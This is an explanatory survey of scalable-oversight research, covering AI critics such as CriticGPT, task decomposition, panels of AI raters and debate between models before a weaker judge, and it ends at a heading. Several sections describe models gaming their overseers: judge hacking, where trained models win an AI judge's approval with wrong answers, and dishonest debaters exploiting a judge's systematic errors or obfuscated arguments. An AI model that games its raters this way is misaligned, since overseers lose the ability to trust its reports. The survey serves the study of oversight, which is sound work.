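Some questions that nobody can answer in full are still partly checkable. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers problems that cross several specialities, where no one expert knows the right answer but each may be able to say that a particular option is wrong. Suppose a question has $K$ options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. A correct model never picks the option the expert ruled out, while a mistaken one picks it with probability $1/(K-1)$. If the model picks ruled-out options on a share $q$ of questions, its accuracy is

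$$1 - (K-1)q.$$

With four options and $q$ at one-sixth, the model is right half the time, and nobody has had to identify a correct answer to work this out. But the calculation works only if the experts reliably rule out wrong options and don't favour the obviously wrong ones. If they rule out only options the model never chooses, $q$ is zero and the model appears perfect.

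## Using AI critics, smaller questions and AI raters

Raters who can't judge an answer on their own may be able to with help from an AI model. The model can point out possible mistakes, answer smaller questions whose answers the rater then combines, or rate the answer in the rater's place. The developer then has to decide how far to trust the model, which was usually trained on people's demonstrations and labels.

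### Training a model to find mistakes

A critic model reads a question and an answer, then writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. This is meant to help raters because checking a comment should be easier than finding the mistake. For example, a rater who would have missed that a program mishandles certain file names may be able to confirm it quickly once a comment points to the line.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an early AI critic at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labellers wrote summaries of particular aspects of a text, then criticisms of a model's summaries, and the team trained a language model to imitate both. Labellers also marked which of the model's own criticisms were valid and helpful, so that the model could learn to rank them.

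The team then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted and tried to hide. Labellers found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with the criticisms.

The writers of these summaries also judged the other criticisms. They considered 73 per cent valid when labellers worked alone and 71 per cent when the critic helped, so the proportion of invalid criticisms barely changed. But labellers made more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

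Planted flaws are a useful answer key because whoever planted them knows where they are, however hard they are to find. But using them doesn't make the critic independent of the people it helps. This critic had learned from the same pool of labellers, and Saunders and colleagues describe its effect as making those labellers more careful. Their measurements also suggest that models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and that this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

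### CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained their critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, mainly on bugs that people had inserted.

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as a code reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this.
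3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
4. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well.

Inserting a bug made critiques easier to rank, because the contractor knew at least one problem that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed less when ranking critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

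CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its comments wrote critiques about as thorough as the model's, with fewer false or trivial complaints than the model made but more than people made working alone. A developer can make the critic write longer lists, which catch more real bugs but also include more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

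They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 per cent of cases they decided the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they found such a problem in 6 per cent of cases. The difference may overstate how much the critique helped, because the critic had already picked out the more suspicious answers and a persuasive but false critique could also lower a rating.

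The team didn't train a new assistant on labels from people who had used the critic, so the benefit to the final model is an assumption. They warn that a critic can remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own, which wouldn't average out. The inserted bugs also differed from the mistakes models naturally make, and most of the programs were short.

### When help makes people overconfident

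People using a critic look for flaws, but a rater who sees an AI's answer first may look for reasons to accept it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this, in which participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, questioned a language model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent. The model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of them.

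Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the others, but the team found no significant benefit in its main tests. In an unplanned analysis, the team found that reading both arguments helped on the questions the model got wrong.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and its argument for it. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

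The list of suggested questions made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who didn't. Specialists thought only about 40 per cent of the questions would lead to useful research, so a better list might have worked.

In both groups, doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true in a second wave of the experiment, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. Misleading search results could have had the same effect, and the two explanations are hard to separate because only ten people did the research without seeing an AI answer.

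Those ten were right 73 per cent of the time on average, so the AI's answers don't seem to have improved overall accuracy. Their scores varied two to three times as much as those of people who saw the AI's answer. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. AI help may have moved everyone's accuracy towards the AI's own 75 per cent, although ten people are too few to be sure.

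The team also reanalysed the exam questions from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the original gain came from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers for the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. However, people may have talked longer with the model about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

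### Choosing what the rater sees

Raters may do better if the helper provides evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters from Prolific.

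The team first combined people and the AI by asking people to judge only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI's 60.5 per cent. Using people's verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then showed other raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the same 280 sentences. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from about 69 to 73 per cent. These raters did better than raters without help when the AI's verdict, which they didn't see, was right (79 per cent against 71), and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86 per cent when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help,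 and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

With evidence-only help and majority voting, combined accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, raters working alone had become accurate enough to bring combined accuracy to 90.3 per cent. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Developers therefore need to keep testing a helpful format as raters gain experience.

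### Breaking the work into smaller questions

Some work is too large for a rater to check, even with an AI critic's help. Nobody can tell whether a summary of a novel is faithful without knowing the novel, but most people can check a summary of a two-page passage.

Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, builds on this. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developer trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly. The person then works with copies of the new model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Each new model learns from answers that the person and the previous model worked out together, so nobody has to recognise a good answer far beyond what those two could produce.

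Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, applies a similar idea to rating. People use their ratings to train a model on a task they can judge, and the model then helps them rate work on a harder task. Those ratings train the next helper. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as only the first step of this process, and they don't know when another would be appropriate.

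Both proposals rely on what Saunders and colleagues call a key assumption, that the helper's task is easier to evaluate than the original one. This is plausible for bugs but less so for a company's strategy, which may fail because its parts don't fit together even if each part looks sensible.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried the approach on whole novels. They trained GPT-3 on people's demonstrations and comparisons to summarise short sections, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Labellers could evaluate the work quickly without reading the whole book, because models trained on the smaller parts helped them with the larger ones. The resulting summaries were sensible, and about 5 per cent matched the quality of summaries written by people.

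A labeller who relies on earlier summaries can check only whether the new summary agrees with them. If the summary of chapter two leaves out the clue that identifies the murderer in chapter thirty, labellers at later stages can't see that it is missing. The final summary can be faithful to everything the labeller read and still be a poor account of the book.

### How trust decays along a chain

If each of ten steps independently preserves 95 per cent of what matters, the share that survives is

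$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

Each step would have to preserve about 99.5 per cent to keep 95 per cent after ten steps. Checking each step helps, but if the checks repair half of the losses, only 78 per cent is left at the end.

Shorter chains lose fewer details. If each summary combines ten pieces, three steps are enough to cover a thousand passages, and a detail has an 86 per cent chance of reaching the final summary. However, the steps may not be independent. If one model writes and checks all the summaries, it may overlook the same kind of detail each time, so its checks will catch fewer omissions than their accuracy elsewhere suggests.

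In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat each step as a game between unequal players and give each player an Elo score, as used in chess. A model's oversight score rises with its general ability, but stays flat when the model is too weak to play or already as good as the task allows. They checked this description with a version of the game Nim, then applied it to debate, the deception game Mafia, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and one called Wargames.

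Under the usual Elo formula, an overseer with score $R_o$ beats a model with score $R_m$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_m-R_o)/400}}.$$

An overseer 200 points weaker than its opponent wins 24 per cent of the time, and one 400 points weaker wins 9 per cent of the time. Overseeing a much stronger opponent therefore requires a game that favours the overseer, as it might if the overseer only had to find one flaw.

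Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer to win, but the overseer has to win more games. Suppose the rules give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and the developer wants to go from a trusted model to one 400 points stronger. If the steps are independent and all of them must succeed, the chances of success are as follows:

| Equal steps | Chance that each succeeds (%) | Chance that all succeed (%) |
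|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 76 | 58 |
| 4 | 85 | 52 |

Two steps are better here than one or four. Engels and colleagues work out the best number of steps for their own games and the conditions under which such a chain can succeed.

Their results are easier to apply to games than to real work, where people may not find out that the overseer lost. Task difficulty also matters. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, and judges did no worse when the debaters were more capable. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were equally hard throughout, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

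### Letting a model do the rating

With AI feedback, a model compares the answers and produces preference labels, which the developer then uses in the usual way. In constitutional AI, a version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, the rating model follows written principles. People still have to write the principles and check that the model applies them as intended.

AI feedback is popular partly because it is cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the low-priced model GPT-5.6 Luna made about 5,000 judgments for less than $2. At the pay rates reported for Project Lily, the same money would buy about two minutes of a contractor's time.

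Developers usually validate an AI rater by comparing its labels with people's on a sample of items, using people's agreement with one another as a benchmark. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) did this on two datasets. On one, the best AI rater had a kappa of 0.75 with the human labels, while people reached 0.92. On the other, the AI rater reached 0.62 and people reached 0.56.

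The second result doesn't show that the AI judged better than people. It may have made fewer random mistakes than an individual rater while sharing the group's biases. Those biases raise its score because it gets credit for agreeing with the group even when the group is wrong. A developer who chooses the AI rater with the highest agreement, or adjusts its instructions to raise agreement, is partly selecting for the same errors people make.

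An AI rater's agreement with people isn't enough to show that it is judging the content of answers. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets contains answers by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A rule that used only which of the two had written an answer matched 68 per cent of the human labels. None of the AI raters did significantly better, though they may still have been judging the content.

AI raters also have biases. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, one of the more accurate raters they tested changed 15 per cent of its verdicts.

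### Why a panel of AI raters adds little

Developers often combine several AI raters in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. If $n$ raters' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Seven raters with an error correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth $7/6.7$, or about 1.04 votes.

A correlation this high can occur when a developer asks one model the same question several times. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for repeated answers from Qwen3 models, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. With the smallest Qwen3 model, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent.

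Using different models helps, but less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it, and treated the majority label from 100 people as correct for each item. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

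The panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely ahead of its best member at 71.8 per cent, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, but nine independent raters of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The Dawid-Skene method and other ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost because the models' errors were correlated.

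Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous statements, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on. But human disagreement explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall.

Newer and more accurate models can share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 preference pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The team also tested ten raters, made by giving each of five smaller open models two sets of instructions.

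| Panel | Raters | Error correlation | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model asked repeatedly (example) | 7 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A panel with more independent votes isn't always more accurate. On the 400 pairs, the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93 per cent of the time, much more often than the ten smaller raters, which were individually much weaker. The number of independent votes matters most when a developer treats agreement as evidence. In one of the team's tests, counting every vote as independent made the difference between two sets of answers look statistically significant in 28 per cent of samples where a test that allowed for correlation did not.

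Raters of a different design can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 50 per cent if their errors had been independent of Jev's. With a second classifier, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent. Most of Jev's confident errors were on items where human raters had also disagreed, so some may be matters of interpretation.

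Extra votes may also add little because the raters are already good. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models graded solutions after being given the correct answer. The best were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, and majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points.

Mixing very different raters is more promising. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had an average correlation of only 0.07. In the fact-checking trial, people's errors also differed enough from the AI's that combining the two beat either alone. A developer needs a set of trusted labels to find such combinations.

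### Judge hacking

Shared errors become more damaging when a developer trains a model to win an AI rater's approval. In judge hacking, the model exploits systematic errors in the rater, or judge, that rewards it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) studied this by training two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. A judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward depended on the judge's estimate of how likely the solution was to be right.

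Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points on average, and in many it fell. The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In one, it rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The wrong solutions the judge accepted were often fluent, with a single error. One was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

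As a check, Wang repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward had caused that model's lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear improvement even with the correct reward, so its lack of progress may have had another cause. But its accuracy didn't collapse as it had under one of the weaker judges, when it fell from 33 to 2 per cent.

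Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations. Within each family of models, the larger judge also accepted fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely, so size alone wasn't a reliable guide. Late in training, the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the others accepted between 76 and 99 per cent.

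Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly the model hacks the judge. The results suggest that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the model, though 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects statistically. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the smaller model than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but the smaller model fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. A second comparison had a result in the same direction.

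The experiment used small models and a single kind of task, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. It also provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they reward, because the only judge smaller than its model could solve the problems about as well as the model could.

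## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

In Wang's experiments, the judge read each solution without help, so nobody pointed out that 5, 8 and 28 don't add up to 31. Debate adds an opponent that has an incentive to point out such errors. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Usually one model plays both sides and learns from the results, while the judge stays the same.

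The judge can be a person or a weaker model and doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that can choose what to argue for should learn that honest answers win more often. But the training rewards persuasion, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, so the debaters may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

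### Halving a sum

Suppose two debaters dispute the total of 1,024 numbers. The true total is 51,294, but debater A claims 51,300. The judge can look up a single number or add two together, but has no time to add up the whole list.

A has to split the list in half and state a total for each half. The two totals must add up to 51,300, so at least one is wrong. Debater B has added up the numbers and points to a wrong half, which A must then split in the same way. The disputed part shrinks to 512 numbers, then 256, and after ten halvings one number is left. A claims it is 53. The judge looks it up, finds 47 and decides for B.

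The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would need only about twenty halvings. A could spread the error over both halves, but then B could challenge either one. If A had told the truth, every total it stated would have been correct, and B would have lost the debate whichever half it challenged.

### What the theory assumes

The 2018 paper generalised this idea in a theorem, which Guan and Hou (2026) summarise in *When Debate Fails*. The theorem concerns a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is working out who can force a win in a board game with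 a limited number of moves. Without an opponent to challenge the argument, the judge could check only problems in NP, where a correct "yes" has a short proof.

Perfect play in a debate may require unlimited computing power. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that a 2023 version called doubly-efficient debate removes part of this requirement. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from much more.

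The theorem also requires the judge to get the final small question right and to ignore everything else, including how confident each side sounds. Real judges aren't like this, so Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proposed rating a debate format by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. A format in which the truth usually wins could still fail this test if one false answer beats all the true ones, which matters because training searches for whatever wins.

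### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the sum example, B could find the wrong half by adding, but some false arguments have a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. B can show with a fast test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be hopelessly slow. So B knows that at least one range contains a factor but can't tell the judge which. If B picks a range at random, A will probably win.

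Here B could show the judge the fast test instead, but many questions have no such shortcut. If the judge rejected every argument that an opponent called flawed without saying where the flaw was, long honest arguments would lose too. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that natural extensions of doubly-efficient debate also have this problem.

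At OpenAI in 2019, Barnes had studied the related problem of how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe this work in *Writeup*, including cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. But cross-examination doesn't help when the opponent can't identify where its own argument fails.

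Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a different game.

1. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the one whose probability it thinks is most wrong.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

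The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If exactly one of the thousand ranges contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor and still rate the whole claim as false. The prover can't exploit these estimates because it hasn't identified which range contains the factor.

The method restricts honest provers too, because their arguments must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An argument that needs all of a hundred independent steps to be true isn't stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 per cent lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37 per cent. An argument with several separate lines of evidence for its conclusion is more likely to be stable.

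Guan and Hou tried to train models to play this game, using reading questions and two copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou argue that scale is only part of the problem, because training may be unable to find the strategy that is best in theory. However, their estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability even before training, so the experiment is weak evidence about more capable models.

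### When the judge makes systematic mistakes

Both games end with a judge checking something small. Suppose the judge in the sum example misreads one number in a hundred. If these mistakes are random, A wins with a false total in at most about one debate in a hundred. But if the judge always reads a smudged 1 as a 7, A can claim a total that is 6 too high, put the whole error in the half with the smudge each time the list is split, and win every debate about that list.

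Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that a judge's systematic errors can let the dishonest side win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

Debate could also require arguments that survive some mistakes by the judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of questions, though nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim may overrule the judge on up to that share of questions. When both debaters have unlimited ability, the claim can win only if some argument for it survives every such set of errors.

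Deciding which questions to measure $\varepsilon$ on is difficult. A judge who errs on 1 per cent of ordinary questions could err on every question that reaches them in a debate, because trained debaters may steer the argument towards the judge's blind spots. A commenter raised the opposite problem. The questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny share of all possible questions, so the attacker could overrule the answers to all of them, and even true claims would lose.

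Another commenter asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ without correct answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers. This is the usual compromise for checking raters, and here too it can miss errors that the team shares with the people it checks.

### Early experiments and hidden text

The first experiments with people used questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. The following year, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, used skilled human debaters, and got better results. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions.

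Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between AI models also helped judges who couldn't see the story. Human judges did better than AI judges.

Hiding the story from the judge is an easy way to give debaters knowledge the judge lacks, but they can then help just by quoting the relevant passage. That shows little about whether debate helps a judge check an argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks in which the judge could see everything. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

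These studies mostly used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael found that debate training raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points, without using correct answers as a reward. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

### Judges who already hold a view

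Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The consultant argued for a randomly assigned side. The AI systems had reference sources to cite. The study ran 448 sessions of each kind.

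| Judges | Debate: before and after (% correct) | Consultancy: before and after (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate helped both groups about equally. It clearly beat consultancy for mainstream judges, but for sceptics its 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer were also much less likely to abandon it after a debate.

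The comparison depends heavily on how often the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth, and about 37 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. If judges reacted in the same way to a more honest consultant that argued for the truth about 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy would match that of debate. Debate is therefore most useful when a developer can't assume that a single consultant is usually right.

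Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always stating 50 per cent would score 0.25, better than judges did after consultancy, so their confidence there was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

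AI judges told to imitate people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5 per cent accurate after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent for AI judges without a persona. This suggests that an AI judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice between a person and a model. But both kinds of AI judge may have learned about COVID-19 in training, so their scores don't show how well they would judge questions whose answers they couldn't already know.

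### When the critic beats the judge

Elasky and colleagues removed two artificial features of earlier tests by letting the judge see the whole problem and not making any model defend an answer it disagreed with. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

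The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate (points) | Checking in consultancy (%) | Checking in debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
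| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first to 7.3 points. The judge improved mostly by getting better at identifying wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash benefited as a judge even though it solved only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own, compared with 62.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

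Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had almost no advantage and the judge checked much less once a critic was involved.

The first condition has stronger support than the second. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's argument scored within 3 points of the critic, about what they would have scored by copying its verdict. In the unsuccessful pairings, copying would have gained them almost nothing. Because the two conditions held or failed together, the five pairings can't show how much checking matters when the critic is honest. It should matter much more when the critic has learned to mislead.

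The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all of the gain. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairings and had no measurable effect on accuracy. In practice, the method is therefore closer to using a stand-alone critic than to the long exchange in the sum example. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that added mathematics, reports improvement in the same three pairings and suggests that judges need a minimum level of ability.

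### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate helps people and AI judges correct mistaken beliefs, and whether groups do better than individuals. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Someone who thinks this might wrongly believe that US policy on these aircraft in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements over three rounds, with no hidden documents.

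The study had 507 human participants in five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which would fit a group of 92 people with 38 right before the debate and 53 after it. With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. But the other three groups that saw debates started between 50 and 52 per cent, and all scored higher afterwards, at 54 to 63 per cent. None of these three improvements was statistically significant on its own, but together they make luck a less convincing explanation. No subject expert checked the statements, so some could be labelled incorrectly.

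Carro and colleagues also combined participants' answers into group votes. In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who is 90 per cent confident outweighs two opponents who are each 40 per cent confident. After the debate, this method was right 65.3 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy for human judges, compared with 62.5 per cent for ordinary voting. These percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case the two methods differed by only two groups. Most of the benefit probably came from combining several judgments rather than weighting them.

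Discussing the debate in small groups did not make participants more accurate. They were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

The AI judges' results varied much more. These are the results for four of the models that answered without instructions to adopt a particular belief.

| AI judge | Before debate (% correct) | After debate (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
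| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly and had little room to improve, while Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. When Carro and colleagues instructed judges to start from a true or false belief, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the other three proprietary models.

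In panels of AI judges, discussion often spread the majority's mistakes. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for those in the majority. Minority judges who started with a true belief gave up the right answer more often than those who started with a false belief adopted it. Requiring a consensus cut accuracy from 93 to 82 per cent in panels where most judges had started with a true belief.

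Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved during discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while seven copies of the same model got slightly worse. The diverse panels also used different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven brought no significant benefit.

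### Training with debate

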